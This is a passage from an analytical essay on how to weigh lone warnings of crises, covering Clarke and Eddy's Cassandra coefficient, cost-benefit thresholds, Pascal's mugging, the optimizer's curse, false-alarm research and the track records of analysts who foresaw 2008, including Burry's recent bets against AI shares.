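The method works here because nobody is certain whether a crisis is coming, so all the predictions fall between 5% and 30%. The real share is above the average prediction if one is coming and below it if not.

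Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on US state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions. It made about 21% fewer errors than simple majority voting, and about 24% fewer than voting weighted by people's confidence.

These questions already had answers, which makes them easier to study than future crises. The method also assumes that people know roughly how common each opinion would be if it were true or false. If most people underestimate how many others believe a false rumour, the rumour will be surprisingly popular. A single warner is even harder to assess, because one person in a thousand is too small a share to compare with a rough prediction. With more warners, it is useful to ask whether there are more than one would expect in a calm year.

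### Clarke and Eddy's test

When a warning comes from only one person, someone has to examine the warner and the argument. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R.P. Eddy, a former member of the National Security Council staff, proposed a method for this in *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017). Clarke was among the officials most worried about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. The book examines seven past cases in which an expert gave an accurate warning and was ignored, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Clarke and Eddy used these cases to derive a "Cassandra coefficient" with 24 criteria under four headings.

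- The warner is a proven technical expert, relies on data, questions accepted views and approaches problems from an unusual angle ("orthogonal thinker"). The warner also feels personally responsible for raising the alarm, is highly anxious and may have an off-putting personality.
- The decision makers may not know whose job it is to respond ("diffusion of responsibility"), may be attached to existing plans ("agenda inertia") or may lack the expertise to follow the argument ("complexity mismatch"). They may also reject the remedy on ideological grounds, fear the consequences of acting ("profiles in cowardice"), settle for half measures ("satisficing") or fail to notice that a threat is unusual.
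- The issue may have no precedent ("initial occurrence syndrome"), contradict a mistaken expert consensus, sound outlandish or be too large to take in ("magnitude overload"). It may also be so plain that people overlook it ("invisible obvious"). The last criterion here is whether a response is available.
- The critics may demand more proof than is possible in time ("scientific reticence"), have a personal or professional stake in the accepted view, lack expertise themselves or insist that now is not the time.

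Users score each of the four categories as high, medium, low or absent, according to The Washington Times (2017). They have no formula for this, and Garber (2017) notes in a review of *Warnings* that Clarke and Eddy rely on the analyst's subjective judgment. Clarke told Big Think that the warner is probably the most important of the four. A typical Cassandra is an internationally recognised expert who often runs the programme that collects the data and has never predicted a disaster before. This last condition rules out permanent pessimists.

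According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke also expects a serious warner to give other experts the data and invite them to prove the warning wrong. Critics should then find a fault in the data or the analysis, not just dismiss the warning. If nobody can disprove it, Clarke recommends the modest step of continuing to watch the danger.

### Testing the criteria

Clarke told Big Think that the criteria could help people tell "who's right and who's Chicken Little". In a review of *Warnings*, Freedenberg instead describes the coefficient as a way to assess the risk that decision makers will ignore a warning, and most of the criteria fit that description better. Busy officials with fixed agendas ignore false warnings as well as true ones, so their inaction doesn't support a warning and is only weak evidence against it.

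We can't tell how well the other criteria work because of how Clarke and Eddy chose their cases. Clarke explained in another Big Think interview that they began with disasters and then looked for an expert who had predicted each one. They had no comparison group of similar experts whose warnings proved false. Suppose that every accurate warner is an expert with data. If half of the mistaken ones are too, this trait has a likelihood ratio of 2, but if nine in ten are, the ratio is only 1.1. Seven accurate warners cannot show which is closer to the truth. A CIA review of *Constructing Cassandra*, a similar book about intelligence failures, criticizes it for ignoring the agency's successes. The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better design, comparing 18 valid health warnings with 13 mistaken ones, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

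A warning can also be wrong even if it passes the test of whether anyone can find fault with the data. The book's living warners include the climate scientist James Hansen, who expects the sea to rise much faster than the UN's climate panel does. Clarke says Hansen's critics never call the data wrong. Clarke's Penn Gazette article *Cultivating Cassandras* explains that Hansen points to a period more than 115,000 years ago when the world was only about 1°C warmer than today and seas were 5 to 9 metres higher. Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that seas could rise that much within 50 years, because the ancient sea level does not show how fast the water rose.

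Peter McCluskey, an investor, tried out the criteria in a review on the Bayesian Investor blog. One of the book's successful warners had predicted Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. McCluskey wrote that thousands of equally competent people warn that something is wrong with some company, and that he ignores most of them because their correct warnings are too hard to tell from their mistaken ones.

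McCluskey then applied the coefficient to the warnings about Madoff, one of the cases from which Clarke and Eddy had derived it. McCluskey judged that ten of the 24 criteria supported the warning, eight clearly did not, and six were unclear but probably did not. The warner scored high, the decision makers moderate, and the issue and the critics low. These scores would have led McCluskey to give the warnings somewhat low priority. McCluskey acknowledged that Clarke and Eddy might have scored them differently, but a method that depends so much on who applies it is hard to test.

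McCluskey also began applying the criteria to other warnings, from al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s to the joke campaign against "dihydrogen monoxide", which is water. The answer each time was "maybe". McCluskey thought the extra uncertainty was useful but doubted that Clarke and Eddy had intended it. McCluskey also remarked that Clarke and Eddy praise warners for relying on data but rely mostly on anecdotes themselves.

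### The warnings Clarke and Eddy endorsed in 2017

The second half of *Warnings* applies the criteria to seven living experts and the dangers they warned of. Clarke and Eddy published this list before anyone knew the outcomes, so it avoids the selection bias in their past cases.

| Danger | Warner | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Laurie Garrett, journalist | Happened: Covid-19 |
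| Gene editing | Jennifer Doudna, biochemist | Partly: edited babies, but no catastrophe |
| Attacks on industrial control systems | Joe Weiss, engineer | Partly: serious attacks, but no general breakdown |
| Rapid sea-level rise | James Hansen, climate scientist | Too early to score |
| Artificial intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | Catastrophe has not happened; no deadline |
| Nuclear winter | Alan Robock, climate scientist | Has not happened; depends on a nuclear war |
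| Asteroid impact | David Morrison, astronomer | Has not happened; no deadline |

Counting either case as a partial success is generous. Later in 2017, investigators found malicious software in the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Weiss had warned about this kind of weakness, but the damage did not spread through a country's infrastructure. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, which alarmed other scientists but did not cause a systemic crisis.

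Nine years without an asteroid disaster or a nuclear winter are almost no evidence of whether Morrison or Robock was right. Large impacts are so rare that Morrison could be right about the risk and never see one. Robock's warning is about what would follow a nuclear war, so only a war could test it directly. Yudkowsky's warning is also unresolved, and people disagree about how far to defer to his judgment on AI.

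The sea-level forecast is the easiest to check because Clarke attached dates to it. At the MIT event in 2017, Clarke suggested that seas could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, and gave the consensus estimate as 3 metres by 2100. But the UN's climate panel had put the likely upper limit at about 1 metre in its 2013 report. By 2023, satellites were measuring a rise of about 4.5 millimetres a year. Even if that rate doubled every ten years, the sea would rise by only about 2 metres in 50 years. Clarke was describing a possibility, not the most likely outcome, but it now looks very unlikely to happen by those dates.

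That leaves the pandemic, which began within three years of publication. It killed many millions of people, though fewer than the 1918 influenza, the scale of disaster described in the book. Four influenza pandemics had occurred in the previous hundred years, so anyone could have estimated, without consulting an expert, that the chance of another pandemic by the end of 2026 was about one in three. One success of this kind is weak evidence for the criteria. A stronger test would check whether the seven warnings came true more often than warnings from 2017 that scored badly.

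## The case for acting on warnings that are probably wrong

When Clarke and Eddy published their list in 2017, a pandemic by the end of 2026 was less likely than not, but preparing for one was still sensible. People insure houses that will probably never burn down, because the loss would be large and the premium is small. The same reasoning can justify acting on a lone warning that is probably wrong.

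### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability of a crisis, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss a precaution would prevent, and C the cost of the precaution. On average the precaution saves p × L × s, so it is worth buying when

p × L × s > C

or, rearranged,

p > C / (L × s)

Suppose a $1 billion measure would prevent a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. It would save $100 billion if the crisis came, so it is worth funding when the probability of the crisis is above 1%. A government that faced a hundred such decisions, each with a probability of 2%, would expect to spend $100 billion and save $200 billion, even though the money would achieve nothing in about 98 of the cases.

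A warning should change what a funder does only if it moves the probability across the threshold. The warner in the first example raised the estimate from 4% to 11%. The $1 billion measure was already worth buying before the warning, and a $20 billion measure with the same effect, which needs a probability of 20%, would still not be worth buying after it. But the warning would change the decision on a $7 billion measure. Buying that measure every year for 1,000 years would cost $7,000 billion and save $4,000 billion. Buying it only after each of the warner's 216 alarms would cost $1,512 billion and save $2,400 billion, even though 192 of the purchases would be wasted.

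In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation for real eruptions, testing what would have happened if officials had acted on a machine-learning forecast based on seismic data. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the forecast would have raised 40 false alarms and still cut losses by about 90%. Even at $2.7 million a life, the New Zealand figure they cite, 63 deaths come to $170 million. If closing the summit for all 41 alarms had saved everyone, the closures would have been worthwhile at up to about $4 million each.

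That result rests on one eruption and assumes that hikers would have obeyed the fortieth closure as readily as the first. At Whakaari in New Zealand, with five eruptions to test, the estimated saving was 36%. For a while, acting on the alarms could also cost more than doing nothing, because the savings came only when a rare disaster struck, so an official who judged the policy during a quiet period might well have cancelled it.

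### Ruin and the price of extinction

The threshold requires a figure for the loss, which is hard to give when everything might be lost. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that cost-benefit analysis fails for "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can never be undone. They treat such harm as infinite because it lasts for ever, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. They would therefore require anyone proposing an activity that might cause ruin to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

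They also have an argument that works even if losses are finite. A gambler who repeatedly accepts a small chance of losing everything will eventually lose everything. If each exposure carries a one in ten thousand risk of ruin, the total chance of ruin is about 10% after a thousand exposures and about 63% after ten thousand. The argument depends on the risk not shrinking. If people learned enough from each exposure to halve the next risk, the total chance of ruin would never exceed one in 5,000.

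Taleb and colleagues would apply this rule only to harm that is both systemic and irreversible. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops but consider the possible harm from nuclear power comparatively limited. Countries recover from banking crises, and have recovered from every pandemic so far, so the ordinary threshold applies to most crises that lone warners predict.

Where the rule applies, it favours lone warners, because it depends on whether harm could spread through the system, not on how likely that is. A warner who can plausibly explain how the harm would spread need not give a probability. But if the losses are infinite, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is as urgent as a one-in-ten chance, and the rule can't guide a choice between two options that both carry some risk of ruin.

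Richard Posner, an American judge and writer on law and economics, preferred to assign a monetary value even to extinction. In *The Japanese Catastrophe* (2011), he defines a catastrophic risk as a very large loss whose probability is very low, or unknown but believed to be low. His 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* proposes dividing what society spends on such a risk by the loss it would cause, which gives the probability at which that spending would be about right. If scientists think the real probability is much higher, society should probably spend more.

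In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) goes through the example of asteroids. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on the danger. Posner supposed that an asteroid two kilometres wide would kill 1.5 billion people and valued each life at $2 million, for a total loss of $3 quadrillion. Spending $4 million a year would match the expected loss if such an asteroid struck once in 750 million years. The scientific estimate was once in 250,000 years, 3,000 times as often.

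Parson accepts that conclusion but points out that the method omits the share of the loss that spending would prevent. If nothing can stop a disaster, no spending on stopping it is justified. Suppose spending E reduces the probability to P = k × E^(−a), where a higher a means spending works better. The total of spending and expected loss, E + P × L, is lowest when E = a × P × L. Posner's rule leaves out the a, so following it leads to too much spending wherever precautions work poorly. For asteroids the omission probably does not matter. The expected loss was $12 billion a year, so $4 million would be well spent if it prevented 1/3,000 of that loss. In 2022 NASA showed that a spacecraft could change the orbit of a small asteroid.

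A danger can justify one precaution but not another. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, imagines a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. Sirens, broadcasts and teaching people to recognise the signs would probably cost less than the harm they prevented. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more than it was worth.

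### Precautions that do harm

Warnings can call for opposite actions. The signers of the 2010 letter to Bernanke feared inflation, while other economists feared that prices would fall if the Federal Reserve bought too few bonds. No policy could have guarded against both. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", since every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Precautions can also hurt people directly. The American swine flu vaccine of 1976 gave some recipients a paralysing illness, and the pandemic it was meant to protect against never came.

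This is a serious problem for a rule that forbids any activity not proved safe. The threshold can accommodate it by counting the expected harm from the precaution, H, as part of its price:

p × L × s > C + H

If the $1 billion measure has a 2% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, its expected harm, H, is $2 billion and the threshold rises from 1% to 3%. When a measure makes one crisis less likely and another more likely, only the difference counts in its favour. H is hard to establish because a warner usually describes the danger in detail but says little about H, so someone else has to estimate it.

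Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, agrees that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster. Milder versions of the precautionary principle are also compatible with the threshold. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

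A hundred warnings might each justify spending 1% of national income under this test, but no country could afford to act on them all. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that governments should consider potential catastrophes together, because each one affects which other risks are worth taking. The threshold is a reasonable guide for measures that are small compared with the whole budget, but less so for large ones.

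### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can make up for any low probability, somebody can justify almost anything by describing a large enough loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the story, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet seems a good bet.

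*Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) quotes a parody in which a lobster multiplies the tiny probability that moon men will attack by the cost of losing civilization. The expected cost is 1,500, while destroying the moon first would cost only 1,000, so the lobster recommends doing so. Healy remarks that Posner's book uses much the same method on much the same kind of scenario.

One of the book's real examples is nearly as awkward. Before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Most physicists thought this practically impossible. Parson reports that the upper limits they calculated for the annual probability ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions. Posner put the loss at $600 trillion,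 using a much lower value of life for very unlikely disasters. The expected loss is then between $1,200 and $12 billion a year. He guessed that the collider's benefits were worth $250 million a year, so the calculation could support either opening or closing it.

Part of the answer is that making a threat bigger doesn't make it more likely to be true. The mugger would promise a larger reward whether or not he could pay it, so the promise has a likelihood ratio of about 1. There is no evidence for the moon men either. A warner who argues mainly from how terrible the outcome would be has likewise given little evidence that it will happen.

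Putting a finite value on the loss also helps. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* describes a dispute between the economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus over a theorem about extreme climate risks. Nordhaus showed that Weitzman's theorem implied a willingness to pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. That price makes sense only if the loss is valued at a trillion trillion dollars. Posner counted 12 billion lives lost in an extinction, half of them future ones. At a more usual $5 million per life, the loss is $60 quadrillion, and removing the same chance is worth $600,000. People who count every generation that might ever live would use a far larger number, so for them a tiny chance of extinction could again justify enormous spending.

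Most lone warnings of systemic crises involve probabilities closer to 1% or 10% than to one in a billion, so they are not Pascal's muggings, in which a huge possible loss seems to justify acting on a minuscule probability. Forecasters can roughly estimate probabilities of 1% or 10% from base rates. Nobody has a track record of distinguishing one-in-a-million dangers from one-in-a-billion dangers, and below some level, multiplying the probability by the size of the loss gives a precise answer that means very little.

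### The optimizer's curse

Even honest estimates can mislead a funder who picks the most alarming one. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even when no estimate is biased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85 above the true value, because picking the highest estimate tends to pick the largest error.

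Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than the paper first reported. In a correction the next year, Smith and Winkler raised their figure for the disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the options' true values are one standard deviation apart.

The same thing happens with warnings. Suppose a hundred analysts each estimate the probability of a different danger, and the true probability is 0.1% in every case. Their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be around 1.6%. A funder who took it at face value would buy the $1 billion measure, although the true probability is only a tenth of the threshold. An advocate's estimates of the loss and of the share a measure would prevent can be too high for the same reason, and multiplying them by the estimated probability compounds the errors.

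The remedy is to shrink each estimate before multiplying. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, recommends starting with a prior, a judgment of how likely each value was before seeing the estimate, and then using Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimate. Suppose that dangers of this kind mostly have probabilities within a factor of three of 0.1%, and that the analyst's estimates are usually off by a similar factor. An estimate of 1.6% should then fall to about 0.5%, which is too low to justify the measure. If the analyst is usually wrong by only 20%, the estimate should barely change.

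A post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can use a group of comparable estimates to work out how far to shrink each estimate toward the prior. Unprecedented dangers have no obvious comparison group, so people will disagree about the prior, and this disagreement often underlies their dispute over a warning. Shrinking also applies to reassuring estimates, so an official who collects opinions and keeps the most reassuring one is making the same mistake and should raise that estimate of the danger.

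### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

A policy that is wasted 99 times in 100 also depends on people still responding to the one real alarm. If each false alarm reduced the public's response by 1%, 99 of them would reduce it by 63%. Tornado warnings provide the best evidence on this, because the share of false alarms varies from place to place.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes did more harm in areas where more of the warnings had been false. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of false warnings raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They also concluded that the weather service could not save lives by issuing more or fewer warnings, because the benefit of catching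 more tornadoes and the harm from more false alarms were about the same size.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people whether they had acted on warnings, which casualty figures do not show. They interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. For each extra ten percentage points in a county's false alarm rate, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet residents did not know that rate. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and residents' impressions did not predict whether they took protective action.

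A record that people are unaware of seems unlikely to change their behaviour so much. The share of false warnings differed only between counties, and the study covered 17 events, so some other difference between the counties could explain the result. Only 11% of the sampled households took part.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find that false alarms made people less likely to heed warnings. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About 87% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents guessed 39% on average. The true share did not predict whether they reported taking protective action, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report it. 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess later warnings.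 However, the behaviour was self-reported, and nearly all the counties had such high shares of false warnings that an effect would have been hard to detect.

The studies suggest that false alarms probably reduce trust, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. None of them tests lone warnings of systemic crises, which come years apart and from different people. Responding to a tornado warning also takes a few minutes in a shelter, while a false alarm that closed schools or businesses for weeks could damage trust more. The risk is smallest for precautions that don't need the public's cooperation, such as stockpiles, research and monitoring. For example, a government can maintain a vaccine factory for fifty years without asking the public to respond to any false alarms.

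### Cheap and reversible steps first

By this threshold, most lone warnings justify cheap measures that people can stop if the evidence turns against them. Investigation is usually the best of these. The $20 billion measure discussed earlier would save $100 billion in a crisis, so it breaks even when the probability of a crisis is 20%. After the warning the probability is only 11%, so buying the measure immediately would lose about $9 billion on average. A study might detect a real danger 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. A positive result would then raise the probability to about 50%. Buying the measure only after a positive result would gain an average of $5.3 billion, minus the cost of the study, which would probably be a small fraction of that.

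Governments often spend very little on studying the possible hazards of new technologies. The European Environment Agency says that over two decades the European Union put only about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology into such studies.

Costly or irreversible measures need more than one person's warning. They are justified only at a higher probability of crisis, the optimizer's curse makes the most alarming estimate unreliable, and the irreversible ones can't be undone if the warner was wrong. A second warning can be enough if it is independent. If another warner with the same record reached the same conclusion from separate evidence, the probability would rise from 11% to 27%, and the $20 billion measure would be worth buying. A second warner who had only read the first one's work would barely raise the probability.

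Waiting for confirmation makes sense only if there is time. Some dangers would do irreversible harm before a study could finish, so a funder has to decide on the evidence available. In such cases, even an expensive temporary measure is especially valuable if it delays the danger long enough for someone to check the warning.

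## How often warnings of financial crises came true

Lone warners contradict the consensus, so their record should be compared with the consensus's. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years, or about 12%. Recessions are much more common than systemic crises, so there are enough of them to measure forecasters properly.

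### How the consensus misses recessions

In April of the year before, private-sector forecasters on average expected output to fall in only five of the 153 cases. They foresaw none of the 70 recessions that came before the Great Recession. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which makes its own forecasts, foresaw six of the 153. The private forecasters improved as the recession approached:

| When they made the forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Likelihood ratio | Share of alarms that came true |
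|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 4.7 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 5.9 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 23 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 27 | 78% |

The false-alarm rate in the top row is only 0.7%, so a consensus forecast of recession more than a year ahead deserves to be taken seriously. A consensus forecast of growth that far ahead provides almost no information. Recessions occurred in 148 of the 1,293 country-years for which the consensus predicted growth, or 11.4%, compared with 11.7% of all country-years. Someone who warns of a recession at that distance is therefore contradicting a forecast that lowers the probability of one by only about a third of a percentage point.

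These counts don't reflect how much growth the consensus expected. A forecast of 0.5% growth is probably more worrying than one of 3%, though both count as "no recession".

The low false-alarm rate and the missed recessions have the same cause. A growth forecast is roughly an average of the outcomes a forecaster thinks possible. Suppose output grows by 3% in a normal year and falls by 3% in a recession. A forecaster who puts the chance of a recession at 12% will predict growth of about 2.3%. At 40% the prediction is still 0.6%, and it turns negative only when the forecaster thinks a recession more likely than not. Hardly anyone knows enough to think so a year ahead, so the consensus forecast is rarely negative, whether or not a recession follows. The careful forecaster in the earlier example likewise made small errors but almost never predicted anything extreme.

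Forecasters also change their minds slowly. An and colleagues found that growth forecasts for a recession year start close to the country's usual rate and begin to fall around the middle of the previous year, but each revision is too small. In January 2008 the average forecast was that American output would grow by about 3% in 2009, but it fell by about 3%.

Forecasters may lack information, or they may lose more reputation by being wrong than they gain by being right. An and colleagues lean somewhat towards the first explanation because forecasters miss strong booms as well. But missed booms fit both explanations, since a forecaster who is afraid to stand out would avoid predicting a boom too.

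### The twelve who foresaw 2008

Some individuals did much better before the 2008 crisis. Seven of the twelve analysts who met Bezemer's four conditions worked at universities or research institutes: Wynne Godley, Michael Hudson, Steve Keen, Nouriel Roubini, Robert Shiller, Jakob Brøchner Madsen and Dean Baker. Jens Kjaer Sørensen was a graduate student in Copenhagen. The other four were the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer, the stockbroker Peter Schiff, the investor Eric Janszen and the commentator Fred Harrison.

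Schiff and Richebächer belonged to the Austrian school of economics, which stresses saving, and Godley built models in the rival tradition of Keynes, but they worried about much the same process. When banks lend more than businesses and households need for production and ordinary spending, the extra money goes into houses and shares and raises their prices. Owners feel richer and can borrow more against what they own, which pushes prices up again. Meanwhile, debts grow faster than the incomes available to repay them.

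Such a boom can end without anyone defaulting. Suppose households earn 100 and add 10 to their debts each year, so they spend 110. If they stop adding to their debts, their spending falls to 100, a drop of 9%. Godley's 2006 forecast relied on this effect. He expected even a small slowdown in the growth of household debt to bring on a long period of weak economic growth before 2010.

Many official and commercial forecasters used models that could not represent this process. Bezemer describes one that American policymakers used, which had about 410 equations but no separate financial sector and no variable for debt. In September 2007 the chairman of the firm that ran it put the chance of a recession below 50%, and a recession began that December. One recession cannot prove such an estimate wrong, but forecasters could hardly have used a model without debt to predict a debt crisis.

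The twelve shared a theory, which is good evidence that they were not guessing at random. It is weaker evidence that the theory gives reliable warnings, because people who worry about debt tend to warn together whether or not a crisis is coming.

Bezemer started with people who were right, which is the main flaw of his study. He did not count the analysts who used similar reasoning about other countries or other years and were wrong, so the study cannot give a false-alarm rate. Twelve successes would be impressive among fifteen such analysts but much less so among several hundred. The four conditions reduce this selection bias, which was discussed earlier, but do not remove it.

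Even the twelve raised some false alarms. Godley and a co-author argued in 2000 that household borrowing could not go on growing and that a recession would follow within years. The United States had a mild recession in 2001, but household borrowing kept growing for several more years. Richebächer was predicting the end of the housing bubble in 2001, and anyone who sold a house on that advice would have missed five years of rising prices. The same warning would have been much more useful to a bank regulator, because limits on risky mortgages would have reduced the eventual losses even if imposed years early.

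The oddest case is Keen, who wrote in 2006 that Australia would be in a recession long before it managed to reduce its debts, and that it might already be in one. He was right about the danger of debt and about the world economy, but Australia was one of the few rich countries to get through the global crisis without a recession.

### Rajan at Jackson Hole

Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, was not among the twelve but gave one of the best-known warnings. In August 2005 he presented a paper at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, which was honouring Alan Greenspan shortly before he retired as the Fed's chairman. In the paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan concluded that it might have.

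Rajan's argument was mostly about pay. A fund manager who sells insurance against a rare disaster might earn 2 each year and lose 50 when the disaster strikes, once in 20 years on average. The strategy loses 0.5 a year in the long run, but a manager has a 77% chance of getting through five years without a disaster, looking skilful and collecting bonuses. Rajan thought that modern finance encouraged managers to take such hidden risks, and the same ones as their rivals. He also warned that banks might stop lending to each other if they lost confidence in one another, as happened in 2007 and 2008.

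The audience was mostly hostile. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise misguided. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, was one of the few who defended Rajan. According to Bezemer, Greenspan was still telling business economists that October that complex financial instruments had made the system more resilient.

Rajan would have failed Bezemer's test because he gave no date. He also described the probability of a meltdown as small, so the absence of one would hardly have proved him wrong. His warning was valuable because he explained how losses could spread and suggested a fairly cheap remedy, which was to make managers keep some of their pay invested in the funds they ran. Officials could have considered this even if they thought a crisis very unlikely.

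### What the 2008 warners predicted before and afterwards

Following the same people through other years gives some idea of their false alarms. The calls below are among their best known:

| Warner | Call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Roubini | Early 2005, with Brad Setser: risk of a "hard landing" in 2005–06 as foreigners stopped financing US deficits | No hard landing in those years |
| Roubini | 2005–06: real US house prices to fall at least 30% in three years; a recession | Recession from December 2007; prices fell that far, but took longer |
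| Roubini | July 2022: a severe US recession and a debt crisis | No recession in 2022 or 2023; a few regional banks failed |
| Schiff | 2006–07: a US financial crisis and economic collapse | Crisis in 2008 |
| Schiff | 2012, in *The Real Crash*: a worse crisis still to come | No collapse of the dollar or of US government finances in the next ten years |
| Keen | 2006: recession in Australia | None until 2020 |
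| Keen | 2008: Australian house prices to fall by about 40% | A small dip, then new highs |
| Burry | Mid-2005: bet against US subprime mortgages | Paid off after about two years |
| Burry | January 2023: "Sell" | US shares up 78% by late 2025 |
| Harrison | 2005: property to turn at the end of 2007 or in early 2008, then a slump | Correct |
| Harrison | Next turn of the land cycle in about 2026 | Too early to score |

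Nobody can calculate a hit rate from this table, because newspapers report bold calls more often than cautious ones. But every warner whose later calls can be scored made at least one serious mistake after 2008. That is roughly what one would expect from Denrell and Fang's work, although economists who missed 2008 have also made plenty of mistakes since.

Someone who correctly predicts a crisis can still be wrong about what to do about it. Schiff's firm steered clients towards foreign shares and bets against the dollar. In 2008 foreign shares fell heavily and the dollar rose against most currencies, so many clients lost money in the crisis he had predicted. Keen made a public bet over Australian house prices, which exposed his error more plainly than most forecasters' errors are exposed. He lost, and in 2010 he walked more than 200 kilometres from Canberra to Mount Kosciuszko as the forfeit.

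Harrison's calls are the easiest to test. His theory is that land prices follow a cycle of about 18 years, and that the rest of the economy follows land. The last turn came in late 2007 or early 2008, so the next is due in about 2026. That date is for the peak in land prices, and the slump comes later, so a peak in 2026 might not be recognisable until 2027 or later. If property markets turn about once in 18 years, the chance that a half-year picked at random contains a turn is around 3%. Harrison's 2005 success was therefore unlikely to be luck, unless dozens of other people were naming dates at the time. A second success would be stronger evidence, because this time people can choose Harrison before they know the result. However, the theory can be tested only once in 18 years, so confirming it will take a very long time.

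### Burry's bets against AI shares

Michael Burry, the hedge fund manager made famous by *The Big Short*, is attracting more attention for his current forecast than anyone else who warned of the 2008 crisis. According to RTÉ, his investors complained bitterly while they waited for his subprime bet to pay off. His later calls have a poorer record. MoneyShow reported that the markets had risen 78% since he wrote "sell" in January 2023. Shares would have to fall 44% from that level to return to where they were when he wrote it.

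Burry's bets against AI shares mostly used put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value as the share price falls. Sherwood News reported that on 30 September 2025 Burry's fund held puts on about 5 million shares of Palantir, a data analysis company, and 1 million shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Palantir puts had cost only $9.2 million, according to a post by Burry quoted in Stocktwits' *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Mocks Media Over His Palantir Short Bet*. Some journalists had mistakenly treated the value of the shares themselves, $912 million for Palantir and $187 million for Nvidia, as the size of his bets.

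His main moves since then, with prices where he or the press has given them, are these:

| Date | Move | Price |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 September 2025 | Held Palantir puts, strike $50, expiring in 2027 | Paid $1.84 a share; Palantir at about $182 |
| By 30 September 2025 | Held Nvidia puts | Cost unknown; Nvidia at about $187 |
| April 2026 | Kept the Palantir bet; bought Nvidia puts, strike $115, expiring in January 2027 | Paid $3.30 |
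| June 2026 | Announced bets against Nvidia and others | Unknown |
| October 2026 | Moved most of his bets on single companies into puts on the Nasdaq 100 and a fund of chip shares | Unknown |
| 5 November 2026 | Sold a quarter of the chip puts | Unknown |
| 12 November 2026 | Doubled the Nasdaq 100 puts, strike about 20% below the market, expiring in early 2027 | Index near 27,000 |
| 20 November 2026 | Bet on a rise in Nvidia | Value had doubled by 25 November |
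| By 25 November 2026 | Sold all the Nasdaq 100 puts | Index briefly 20% below its October high |

Quartz (2026) reports the April purchase and quotes Burry's view that Palantir was worth "well under $50/share". *Behold the Bull-Trap* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gives the details of the early November trades, though Burry's own account is the only source for them. The Korea Daily's *Michael Burry — 'Big Short' Investor Drops Nasdaq Bear Bet in 2 Weeks* (2026) reports the rest of the 2026 trades.

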